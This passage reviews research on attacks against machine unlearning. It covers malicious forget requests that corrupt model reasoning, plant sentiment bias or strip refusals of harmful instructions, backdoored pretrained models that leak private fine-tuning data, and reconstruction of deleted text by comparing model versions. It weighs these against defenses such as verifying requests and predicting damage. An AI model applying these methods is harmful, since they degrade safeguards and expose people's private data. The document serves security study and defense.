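The attacker computes this inner product for each available example and asks the provider to forget those with the highest values. For instance, if g_J = (1, 0) and three examples have gradients (0.9, 0.4), (0.1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.8), the inner products are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Forgetting the first example helps the attack most, and forgetting the third hurts it.

This inner product also governs how accidental damage spreads from one prompt to another. The attacker searches for overlap that causes a particular kind of harm, whereas an honest requester doesn't choose requests for their overlap. For example, to make a model read a negative film review as positive, the attacker would probably ask it to forget negative reviews with similar wording.

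Long reasoning makes the method less effective, because the signal is spread over many tokens. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to words that tend to steer the reasoning, such as "exciting" in a positive review.

The experiments used three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two ordinary language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers first fine-tuned each reasoning model, then chose 20 target questions that it answered correctly. They used four unlearning methods, though not all four in every experiment: GA, gradient difference (GD), GA with a penalty for drifting from the original predictions, and RMU. In the main tests, they fine-tuned two of the reasoning models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then applied GA.

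An attack counted as successful only if the final answer was wrong and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the reasoning consistent with that answer. With white-box access, the attacker could either select unaltered training examples for deletion or append the same optimized 20-token string to each example in the forget set. Both methods did better than random choices when the forget set was 1% to 5% as large as the training data, and the added string did more harm than selection alone. In one comparison at 5%, the optimized string succeeded three times as often as a random string.

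In a successful case, a model that had correctly classified a review as negative switched to positive after unlearning and cited the word "superior" from the review as evidence. In a failed case, the answer changed but the reasoning still supported the correct one.

These tests are narrow. With 20 targets, each question accounts for five percentage points, so the success rates are coarse even when averaged over three evaluations. Film reviews have only two possible labels, which makes a wrong answer easy to produce, whereas getting a model to give one particular false date or name would be harder. A white-box attacker who selects from all the training examples also has more choice than a real user, who could normally request deletion of only their own data.

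In the black-box test, the attacker knew neither the target model nor its training data. They fine-tuned a different model on Twitter posts, used it to prepare the forget texts, and submitted those texts to a provider whose model was trained on film reviews. The attack transferred between models, with scores of 0.85 and 0.94 for two of the pairs. Each score is a success rate divided by the highest one in the comparison, so 0.94 means 94% of the best result, however high or low that was. The attack also required the provider to unlearn texts its model had never trained on, so a provider that checked requests against its training data could refuse them.

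The paper tests two related attacks. One damages the model's written reasoning but leaves the final answer intact. Under one unlearning method, the written reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 40% of its original score when the provider had it forget 2% of the data, and about 70% when it forgot 10%. The final answers scored at least as well as before. A provider who tested only the answers would miss the damage, which would affect people who rely on the written reasoning to check a model's work.

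The other attack targets the ordinary language models, using TOFU's invented authors, and removes knowledge rather than planting false answers. With RMU, the chosen deletions left Mistral almost completely unable to answer the target questions, whereas random deletions lowered its score by about 38%.

### Lasting bias about a subject or brand

A company might want a chatbot to speak badly of a competitor, and a political group might want it to favor one side of a dispute. No published study appears to have used forget requests to give a language model a lasting bias of this kind. The closest experiments either give the attacker control of the unlearning or use much simpler models.

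Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, showed that whoever carries out the unlearning can change a model's general tendencies at the same time. They replaced RMU's random vector with a meaningful direction, so that the hidden state h of a forget text moves toward

h + c · w

where w is a direction associated with a concept and c sets how far to move. To find w for positive sentiment, they trained a simple classifier to separate the hidden states of positive film reviews from those of negative ones. The forget texts themselves were about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

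The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. In the last two columns, the model had to label negative reviews.

| Model | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU | Negative reviews labeled negative | Negative reviews labeled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 82.5 | 13.3 |
| Unlearned toward a random direction | 25.4 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 16.8 |
| Unlearned toward positive sentiment | 26.5 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 44.9 |

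Both unlearned models lost the hazardous knowledge and kept most of their MMLU score, so a provider could hardly distinguish them with its usual tests. However, the second model classified nearly half of the negative reviews as positive.

Dang and colleagues obtained similar effects with other concepts. When they used a direction associated with refusal, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them. When they instead removed that direction from the forget texts' hidden states, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%, although the MMLU score also fell by almost nine points. They report that the method can also shift truthfulness and stereotypical bias.

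The sentiment results concern how a model labels reviews in general, not its opinion of a particular company. Dang and colleagues caution that their experiments don't establish that arbitrary concepts can be controlled reliably. Some comparisons are also hard to interpret. After unlearning toward a random direction, Mistral 7B gave an invalid answer to 93.2% of the positive reviews in one test, which makes that version a poor baseline. Most importantly, an outside requester cannot influence the choice of w.

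In Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, the bias does come from the requests. The models were small classifiers that predict how students will perform, and the attacker could not alter the training data. The attacker searched for records whose deletion would widen the gap between two groups of students while keeping overall accuracy high. The researchers measured the gap as

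½ · ( |TPR_a − TPR_b| + |FPR_a − FPR_b| )

Among students with a positive outcome, TPR is the share for whom the model predicts one. Among the other students, FPR is the share for whom it wrongly predicts one. The groups are a and b. If the model predicts success for 90% of successful women and 80% of successful men, and for 20% of the other women and 10% of the other men, the gap is 0.10.

In one test on the records of 649 students, the chosen deletions increased the gap between the sexes by about 2.1 times its original size. Random deletions increased it by less than 0.1 times that size, even when they all came from one group. The classifier was still about 90% accurate. The original gap was small, so it may still be small after a large relative increase. The attack also transferred to classifiers with a different design, where it increased the gap by slightly more than its original size.

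The method is hard to apply to a language model. A classifier trained on a few hundred records can change noticeably when a few of them are removed, and the attacker has a single number to optimize. But a large language model's portrayal of a company comes from many texts and appears in many kinds of answers.

In other work with generative models, Orsingher and colleagues measured accidental bias, and the proxy attack by Li and colleagues damages a model's knowledge of demographic groups without giving it an attacker-chosen opinion of them.

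The experiments on refusals suggest that a competitor could submit favorable reviews of a product as text to forget, hoping that criticism would replace praise just as helpful answers replaced refusals. The attack could only bring out an opinion that the model was already fairly likely to express. It might also make the model stop discussing the product altogether or describe similar products less favorably, including the competitor's own.

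## Experiments with tampered pretrained models that leak private data

In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid and colleagues describe an attacker who uses unlearning to tamper with a pretrained model before publishing it. The victim does no unlearning, and the leak appears when they fine-tune the model on private data.

### Unlearning noisy copies

A common remedy for overfitting is to also train on slightly altered copies of each text. The attack reverses this by making the model unlearn such copies beforehand. Rashid and colleagues reasoned that this should make the model fit the exact texts more tightly, and they support the claim with experiments but not a proof.

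To make the noisy copies, the attacker randomly changes about 10% of the characters or 30% of the words in each text that the victim may hold. The attacker then solves

maximize over θ:  L(θ; D′)  subject to  L(θ; D*) ≤ b

Here L is the training loss, D′ is the set of noisy copies, and D* is a set of 500 ordinary Wikipedia passages. Without the limit b, gradient ascent (GA) could ruin the model, and nobody would want to use it. Rashid and colleagues call the limited version bounded unlearning. Its effect can be measured in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. For example, if the loss on the Wikipedia passages starts at 2.0 and b is 2.1, the model's perplexity on them can rise by at most 10.5%.

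The bound applies only to the published model on ordinary text, so it doesn't guarantee good performance after the victim fine-tunes the model. In one test with Llama 2 7B, perplexity on the victim's validation texts was 9.15 without tampering and about 11.0 with it. Rashid and colleagues call the change in perplexity negligible. That description fits their other tests, where the change stayed within about 4%, but not this one. Even so, a victim would notice the difference only by fine-tuning an untampered copy for comparison.

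### Telling whether a text was in the private data

Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. This can reveal private information even when the attacker already has the text, for instance if the data comes from a clinic that treats a single illness. The simplest method assumes that texts with a low loss were in the data. A better one measures how much lower the loss is than it was under the original pretrained model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

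Rashid and colleagues tested 500 texts from the fine-tuning data and 500 similar texts from outside it. The attacker had unlearned noisy copies of both groups, so the tampering alone can't explain a difference between the groups. There were two datasets, one of news abstracts and one that mixed Wikipedia text with 1,000 texts containing personal details such as addresses and phone numbers.

The table gives results for the better method, in percent, first without tampering and then with it. AUC is the probability that a random private text looks more like training data than a random text from outside the private data, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is the share of private texts that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of the outside texts. LoRA, or low-rank fine-tuning, trains only a few added weights.

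| Model and fine-tuning | Private data | AUC | Texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, full | News | 81.0 → 88.4 | 1.6 → 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, full | Personal details | 84.8 → 95.7 | 19.2 → 61.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full | News | 80.7 → 86.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full | Personal details | 90.6 → 94.9 | 24.2 → 51.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | News | 74.6 → 81.1 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | Personal details | 69.2 → 75.8 | 7.4 → 10.6 |

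The last column matters most to an attacker who needs to be sure about individual texts. With full fine-tuning on personal details, tampering roughly tripled the share identified on Llama and doubled it on GPT-Neo. On news, this method identified almost nothing with confidence, but with the simple method, tampering raised the share identified on Llama from 8.2% to 21.4%.

LoRA gave the victim considerable protection, probably because the model memorizes less when fewer weights change. A version of LoRA that stores the model's weights in four bits each gave similar results. The researchers tested GPT-Neo only with full fine-tuning.

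They also tried a more direct form of tampering from another 2024 attack, which trains the pretrained model on the candidate texts. On Llama and the news data, the attack's AUC was 76.6%, lower than with no tampering. The tampering had also lowered the loss on the outside texts, which made the two groups hard to tell apart.

### Completing private texts

In data extraction, the attacker knows how a private text begins and tries to recover the rest. Rashid and colleagues assumed the attacker knows the first 20%. Before publishing the model, the attacker adds 15 to 20 wrong tokens to each known opening and trains the model to unlearn the resulting text. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the attacker prompts it with the opening alone.

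The next table shows how many of 500 texts the attacker recovered, first without tampering and then with it. The pretrained model itself generated the wrong endings.

| Model and fine-tuning | News | Personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, full | 93 → 177 | 8 → 32 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full | 79 → 120 | 42 → 103 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 6 → 18 | 0 → 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, four-bit LoRA | 5 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

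Endings made of random words worked less well than the model's own endings, recovering 124 news texts and 15 texts with personal details from the fully fine-tuned Llama. The model's own endings may work better because they are its most likely wrong answers, so unlearning them makes the model more likely to produce the true ending.

An attacker who knew half of each text recovered 326 news texts and 72 texts with personal details. Because the attacker must know how a text begins, the attack is better suited to records with a fixed format, which might start with a name and a date of birth, than to private letters.

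### Differential privacy as a defense

Differential privacy limits how much any single training text can affect the finished model. During training, the victim caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Adding or removing one text can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee.

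Rashid and colleagues don't say which model they used for this test. Without the defense, the membership inference attack on the tampered model had an AUC of 86.2%, and the extraction attack recovered 19 texts. At ε = 10, the AUC fell to 61.2% and the number of recovered texts to 4. The attacker identified only 1.4% of the private texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, barely better than guessing. The defense worked well, although ε = 10 formally allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 22,000 when one training example is added or removed.

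The defense raised perplexity from about 67 to about 101. The researchers say this makes the model almost unusable and doubt that the defense is practical. But loosening the privacy guarantee to ε = 50 lowered perplexity only to about 97, so the capped gradients or the training settings may have raised it more than the noise did. Better settings might make the increase smaller.

### Leaks that begin with the victim's own unlearning

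*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes another way to tamper with a pretrained model. The attacker builds traps into the weights before publishing the model. Here too, the victim's fine-tuning causes the leak, because it writes individual private examples into the traps. Each trap closes after catching one example, so later training doesn't overwrite it. The attacker doesn't use unlearning, but has to read the fine-tuned weights to recover the examples.

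A publisher could also try to tamper with a model so that it leaks private data only after the victim unlearns something. In their review of attacks on unlearning, Li and colleagues describe triggers that a deletion request activates and the recovery of private data by comparing two versions of a model, but not an attack that combines them. Such an attack seems feasible because tampering can make a model memorize more, and memorized text is easier to recover by comparison.

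### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

The victim's own unlearning can also leak data from a model that nobody has tampered with. Removing a text changes the model's behavior on that text more than on most others, so someone with both versions of the model can compare them to look for that change.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, tested this on two language models of about 1.3 billion parameters, but only after fine-tuning them as text classifiers. The models classified the writer of a comment as young or old, or as having a high or low income. In one test, an attacker who could see only the models' scores before and after retraining correctly identified about 28 of 64 audited texts with a single mistake. Against the approximate methods, the attacker's best results ranged from about 10 to 22 texts.

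With access to the weights, the attacker could also reconstruct a deleted text. The change in weights points roughly along the deleted text's gradient, so the attacker searches for a text whose gradient points the same way. After gradient ascent removed one text out of 1,000, this search recovered about 81% of its words from Pythia and 44% from OPT. The method also has to infer the text's category label, and a model that only continues text has no such labels.

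Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted deleted text from models that do generate text, Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. The provider fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then started again from the pretrained weights and left out 10% of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text, or the question in the case of TOFU's invented authors, and scored each possible next token by

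log q = log p_after + w · (log p_before − log p_after)

The two probabilities come from the model after and before unlearning, and w sets how much the score exaggerates their difference. Suppose the original model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.4 and "asthma" 0.3, and the retrained model gives them 0.4 and 0.05. With w = 2, the score q is proportional to p_before²/p_after, which is 0.4 for "diabetes" and 1.8 for "asthma". The attacker chooses "asthma" because unlearning made it much less likely. To avoid nonsense, the attacker considers only tokens that were reasonably probable under the original model.

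The table gives the percentage of deleted texts recovered exactly, first from the original model alone and then by comparing both versions.

| Deleted text | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| News | 10.1 → 22.4 | 38.4 → 43.8 |
| Invented authors | 7.0 → 12.0 | 9.3 → 13.3 |
| Biology papers | 6.9 → 19.2 | 5.0 → 7.5 |

The retrained models alone leaked at most 1.3%. For Llama on news articles, most of the exposure therefore came from the attacker still having the old model, and comparing the old and retrained models added only 5.4 points. On Phi-1.5, the comparison more than doubled the recovery of news articles and biology papers. In a test with artificial patient records, it raised the share recovered from 14% to 21%.

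This leak occurs even with exact retraining, the ideal form of unlearning, so it is not collateral forgetting. Wu and colleagues found that approximate unlearning leaked less to their attack. On the invented authors, comparing versions raised Phi-1.5's figure from 7.0% to only 7.3% after GA and 8.0% after negative preference optimization (NPO). These methods had damaged the model's other answers so much that the difference between the versions no longer pointed clearly to the deleted text.

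### Recovering text without a known opening

The main attack in *TRACE* (2026) does not require knowing how a deleted text begins, but it does require the weights of both versions of the model. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, GA changes only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the forget set, so comparing the two versions reveals which tokens the deleted texts contained.

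The attacker then assembles these tokens into sentences, keeping the candidates with the highest values of

(P_after − P_before) / P_before^A

P is the candidate's perplexity under each version of the model, and A grows with the candidate's length. With A = 2, a sentence scores 4.5 if its perplexity rises from 2 to 20, but only 0.004 if it rises from 50 to 60. The formula favors sentences with low perplexity under the original model and much higher perplexity under the unlearned one.

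On Llama 2 7B, this attack exactly recovered about 94% of deleted news sentences when GA removed eight at a time, and 74% when it removed 128. For batches of eight, the same search recovered 37.5% when it used only the original model's perplexity. Storing the unlearned model at lower precision hardly affected the attack.

The models had been fine-tuned for five passes over their data, and memorization greatly affects how much an attacker can recover. *TRACE* also used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to test a black-box attacker who sees only token probabilities. That attacker recovered 27.5% of the news sentences after four passes of fine-tuning and 57.5% after six.

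Exact retraining greatly reduced the leak in this study, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. This is probably because *TRACE* relies on which embeddings changed. GA changes few embeddings, while retraining would also change those of the retained words, hiding the deleted words among them.

In *TRACE*, adding noise during unlearning made the deleted text harder to reconstruct. At the highest noise level, the average overlap between reconstructed and deleted text fell from 0.88 to 0.41, a better result than the paper's conclusion that simple defenses offer limited protection suggests. The unlearned model's perplexity on the deleted text also fell, from 20.2 to 16.3, so it forgot somewhat less. *TRACE* didn't measure how much the noise harmed other answers, but Wu and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their own attack severely damaged the model.

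### Who would have both versions?

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that legal compliance usually requires a provider to take the old model offline as soon as the new one is ready. For a closed model, this rules out most outside attackers. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could have saved the old model's token probabilities, but would have had to query the right texts before they were deleted.

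The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Inside a company, engineers and auditors may have access to old versions kept for rollback. A provider could restrict that access and handle many deletions in one update, but batching alone doesn't seem to be enough, since 74% of a batch of 128 could still be recovered.

### Added exposure of retained data

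Unlearning may also expose people who never asked to have anything removed. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers, retrained them without some of the pictures, and applied a standard membership inference attack to the pictures that remained. On four datasets, the attack recognized 72% to 82% of the retained pictures as training data before unlearning and 83% to 91% afterwards. A second table in the paper gives somewhat higher figures for the same kind of test.

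Fu and colleagues explain that without the deleted pictures, training fits the remaining ones more closely. Their measure leaves some doubt because it counts only retained pictures, so an attack that called more pictures of every kind "training data" would also score higher. They do report that the gap in accuracy between retained and never-seen pictures grew, but only from 24.2 to 26.4 points.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that many retained examples became more exposed. Despite the paper's title, this result also comes from an image classifier. *UNO* (2025) found little sign of added exposure in image generators. The simple loss-based attack it used did little better than guessing even before unlearning, so it could have missed a real increase.

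There is even less evidence for language models. Fu and colleagues tested one with 70 million parameters, again as a text classifier. By comparing versions of the model, they could sort texts into deleted, retained and never used in training, with an overall score of up to 73.7%, where guessing would give about 33%. The comparison therefore reveals retained texts as well as deleted ones, but they did not measure whether the retained texts were harder to identify before the unlearning. They also note that membership inference works poorly on large language models because texts inside and outside the training data share so many phrases.

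Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't influence what the provider deletes. A malicious requester could, and the choice of what to delete might matter. In one of their tests, the score for recognizing retained pictures was 79.6% when the provider had deleted heavily distorted pictures and 45.3% when it had deleted ordinary ones.

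## Tests of checking requests before acting on them

Many of these attacks produce a model that passes the usual tests after unlearning, so it would be safer to catch a bad request beforehand. The most basic check is whether the data to be forgotten was in the training set.

### Requests for data that the model never saw

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning without this check on image classifiers. They submitted requests to forget 10 to 100 pictures that looked like ordinary training pictures but contained faint alterations. Gradient ascent (GA) on these pictures reduced test accuracy to as low as 3.6% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for ImageNet, a much larger dataset. After honest requests of the same size, the CIFAR-10 classifier was still about 87% to 88% accurate.

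Let X be the submitted pictures and g(X) the loss on the retained pictures after the provider has unlearned X. The attacker starts with genuine training pictures and repeatedly adjusts them to raise that loss:

X → X + η · ∇g(X)

A white-box attacker can simulate the provider's unlearning and compute this gradient directly. With 10 altered pictures, accuracy on the retained pictures fell by an average of 90.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.0 on ImageNet. With 100, it fell by 92.4 and 96.7 points, respectively. Adding a retain loss gave almost no protection. Huang and colleagues report the best result from a search over attack settings, so these figures somewhat favor the attacker.

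A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient by adding and subtracting random noise Δ:

∇g(X) ≈ ½ · ( g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ) ) · Δ

This attack relies on g, the loss after unlearning, so the attacker would need the provider to unlearn many trial versions and reveal the resulting losses, which makes the attack less realistic. The CIFAR-10 results are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after this attack, but the largest drop in the detailed results is 38 points, which would leave accuracy near 50%. An attacker could instead prepare the pictures on their own classifier. This lowered the target's accuracy on retained pictures by an average of 48.4 points with 10 pictures, but only 3.6 points with 100.

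Kim and colleagues found that when a forget request included facts the language model had never learned, unlearning did much more damage to the model's other knowledge, even though the researchers had not optimized those facts to cause harm.

### Six ways to verify a picture

Huang and colleagues tested six ways to compare a submitted picture with the training set. In each, the provider rejects a picture that differs too much from every stored original.

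Four of the schemes use image hashes, short codes that similar pictures share, so the provider doesn't have to keep the pictures. Average hashing records which parts of a shrunken picture are brighter than average, and difference hashing records which parts are brighter than their neighbors. Perceptual and wavelet hashing summarize broader patterns of light and dark. The fifth scheme, LPIPS, compares a neural network's representations of two pictures. The sixth measures the distance between pictures pixel by pixel and requires the full training set.

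The threshold has to allow for honest people whose copies differ slightly from the originals. Huang and colleagues simulated such copies by saving pictures as JPEG files, which loses some detail. They then measured the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and here means the probability that a malicious picture is farther from the originals than an honest copy is.

The AUC was above 0.7 in most cases when the attacker altered pictures freely, but it often fell well below 0.5 when the attacker kept the alterations small, which made the attack only slightly less effective. With small alterations, the malicious pictures were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so a threshold strict enough to reject most malicious pictures would also reject most honest requests. LPIPS worked very well against unrestricted alterations but was the weakest scheme against small ones.

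All six schemes have rough counterparts for text. A provider could store hashes of training passages, count the words that differ between two texts, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Unlike pictures, text doesn't change when it is saved again, so a provider could require an exact match, apart from spacing and capital letters. A looser comparison would probably let padded forget sets through, because padding changes so little of the text.

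Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, give the example of two sentences that differ only in the speaker's name, Alice or Bob. Their filter compares new requests with earlier ones, not with the training data, to keep damage from overlapping requests from accumulating. It discards a passage that closely resembles an earlier one unless leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. They tested their full method, which includes this filter, on sequences of up to 300 requests.

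Exact matching would reject many honest requests, because someone who wants a model to forget their address may never have seen the web page that contained it. The provider may also lack the original training data, and membership inference is too unreliable on large language models to use instead.

### Forgetting the provider's own copies

Huang and colleagues suggest using the submitted picture only as a search query. The provider finds the closest training pictures and unlearns those, so the attacker's alterations never enter the training process.

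The attacker can still choose which genuine pictures to submit. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten training pictures and unlearned each set with gradient ascent. After unlearning a normal set, the classifier had an error rate of 3.8% on the retained pictures, but after the worst set the rate was 30.9%. To exploit this, an attacker would need a way to predict which set does the most damage, such as access to a similar classifier.

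Finding the right training examples is harder for text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 4,616 popular songs and 50 books. They found parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. The lyrics also turn up in unexpected places, such as program code and a restaurant review.

In tests where each request covered 50 works, the provider searched a corpus for matching text and unlearned what it found. A passage counted as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 100 exactly. With a keyword search and a simplified version of negative preference optimization (NPO), the number of extractable passages fell by an average of 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for works nobody had asked to remove. Searching for the provider's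 own copies would keep an attacker's wording out of the unlearning data, but this version of the method didn't reliably target the requested works.

### Predicting damage from the texts

*PreUnlearn* tests whether a provider can predict the effects of forgetting a text before changing any weights, which checking the text's source doesn't reveal. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using GA, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

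Damage was measured by the rise in perplexity. After unlearning with gradient ascent (GA), Llama's perplexity rose by an average factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 on different subjects. In a multiple-choice test of the same knowledge, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. A large rise in perplexity can therefore come with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

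The quantity to predict is the damage to an evaluation set e relative to the forgetting achieved on the forget set f:

ρ = log(P_e,after / P_e,before) / log(P_f,after / P_f,before)

P is perplexity. A score of 0 means no damage to the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The average factors above correspond to scores of about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.53 for different subjects.

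The predictor uses 80 numbers that describe the two sets of texts, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings. That distance was the most informative of the 80. Unlearning did less damage when the sets were farther apart, which fits the theory that damage spreads through overlap.

The researchers fitted three kinds of statistical model. They tested each on nine subjects in turn, fitting it on the other eight, and then on a tenth subject they had set aside. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ρ that the predictions explain. Each row uses the statistical model that did best on the first nine subjects, because a provider would have to choose one before seeing a new request.

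| Model and unlearning method | Nine subjects in turn | Tenth subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, GA | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The predictions remained accurate for UNDIAL on the new subject, but for GA and NPO they explained only about half of the variation. The test was also small, with only one held-back subject.

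*PreUnlearn* recommends the predictor mainly for ranking requests by risk, so that a provider knows which to examine first. The evidence for this use is inconsistent. The paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, but one of its tables gives 0.59 for Llama on what the paper describes as the same test. It does not explain the difference.

A provider would have to run unlearning many times to fit the predictor, and probably again for each new model or method. The predictor estimates damage only to the evaluation sets the provider supplies. All the forget sets were ordinary Wikipedia passages, so nobody knows how the predictor would perform on a request designed to do harm.

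### Building the forget set from a name

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, the requester supplies only a name, with a short description if the name is ambiguous. The provider asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the items that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. It then asks how each item relates to the person, building a network of associations over two or three rounds.

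Next, the provider follows random paths through the network, favoring the links the model recalls most often. The model turns each link into a question whose answer is the person, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. The provider can use questions about neighbors, drawn from paths that avoid the person, as a retain set.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over eight famous people from the RWKU benchmark. The comparison forget set is material that RWKU's creators prepared with Wikipedia and GPT-4. TriviaQA tests general factual recall. All scores are out of 100.

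| Method and source of forget set | Forgotten person (lower is better) | Neighbors | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.8 | 69.0 | 40.6 | 42.4 |
| GA, Wikipedia | 59.6 | 63.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| GA, name only | 53.7 | 63.8 | 29.6 | 41.3 |
| GD, Wikipedia | 52.6 | 64.5 | 37.1 | 39.8 |
| GD, name only | 48.6 | 58.4 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| NPO, Wikipedia | 64.0 | 65.1 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
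| NPO, name only | 33.0 | 40.4 | 16.6 | 41.2 |

With each method, the model forgot more about the person when the provider started from a name. The paper says that the approach preserves overall utility, which is true on MMLU but not on TriviaQA, where the score fell by more than half with NPO. Using the model's own memory may not be the cause, because a forget set based on Wikipedia gave similar results with NPO: 36.9 for the person, 45.3 for neighbors and 15.3 on TriviaQA.

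The results were more mixed for two of TOFU's invented authors. With GA, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.149 using the name-only forget set, and to 0.035 using the actual training questions. Overall utility was higher with the name-only set (0.516 against 0.331), but the score on real authors fell from 0.167 to 0.005, whereas it rose slightly to 0.192 with the training questions. Invented details in the forget set may have contributed to this drop, since Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse on real authors when a request included facts the model had never learned.

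However, false statements in the forget set did not seem to matter much on RWKU. GA's results barely changed when the researchers varied the share of correct statements from 0% to 100%. This may be because a false statement the model makes consistently is still part of what it has learned. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep such statements in their forget sets because the model would repeat them to users.

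The provider's method can also miss details. For one invented author, it recovered the birthplace, a literary prize and several book titles, but not the parents' occupations. A person whose request depended on a missed detail would have to supply it, and the provider would again be relying on outside text.

### Which checks could stop which attacks

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment included both the attack and the check, and "inferred" means that the answer is based only on how the attack and the check work. The last column lists defenses against each specific attack, some of which act during or after unlearning.

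| Attack | Matching against training data | Predicting damage | Forget set built from a name | Specific defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered training data | Loose match: no (tested on images). Exact text match: yes (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Using the provider's own copies: yes (inferred) |
| Padding with common words | Exact match only (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Scope-aware Unlearning: partly (tested) |
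| Refusals submitted as text to forget | Partly (inferred) | Only if the evaluation set covers refusals (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Refusal classifier: mostly (tested) |
| Legitimate proxy entities | No (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | No (tested with a simpler method) | Overlap screening and repair: mostly, for listed targets (tested) |
| Genuine examples chosen to do harm | No (tested on images) | General damage at most (inferred) | Mostly (inferred) | None tested on the request itself |
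| Many overlapping requests | No (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | No (inferred) | Redundancy filter: promising (tested on request sequences) |

Building a forget set from a name keeps out padding and disguised refusals only if the provider uses any accompanying description just to identify the person, not as text to forget.

The proxy attack still gets past this defense. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the forget set already consisted of what the model knew about the named entities. Recovering that knowledge more thoroughly might even help the attacker, since the model tended to lose knowledge of the target and the proxies together.

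A provider could detect a proxy request by predicting the damage it would cause, if the target were among the provider's evaluation sets. But *PreUnlearn* compares texts using embeddings from a separate model, while the attacker looks for overlap between the proxy and the target inside the model that will undergo unlearning. *PreUnlearn* could therefore give a low risk score to a proxy with little obvious connection to the target.

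The damage from padding is hard to predict for a similar reason. A few extra polite phrases barely change a text's average embedding, and the damage appears only on prompts that contain the same words. Exact matching against the training data would catch the padding, but it would be less reliable against refusals, because the model's safety training probably included many standard refusals and some submitted ones could match them.

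A contributor who plants a trigger usually needs to delete particular training examples. A system that accepts only names would prevent the contributor from choosing those examples, but it can't handle every honest request. Someone may want a model to forget one leaked document, or a company may have to withdraw a specific set of customer records. To handle these requests, the provider has to accept texts or record numbers, which again lets a contributor choose which genuine examples to remove.

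## What is known about deployed systems and real erasure requests

The attack experiments assume that a provider answers a forget request by changing the model that everyone uses. The large providers say people can complain about personal information in a chatbot's answers or object to the use of their data in future training. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its public instructions for such requests that it changes a model's weights in response.

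### How providers handle requests

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to ask the company to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The requester doesn't need an account, but has to supply the information, links to chats that contain it, reasons for removing it and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers factors such as the person's role in public life and the age of the information, and may refuse the request.

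OpenAI doesn't explain there how it keeps the information out of responses. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* also mentions removing verifiable personal data from model outputs, and its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions removal from ChatGPT responses. OpenAI trains its models to decline some requests for private information, but it presents this as a general safeguard, not as a response to one person's erasure request. None of this rules out that the company uses unlearning.

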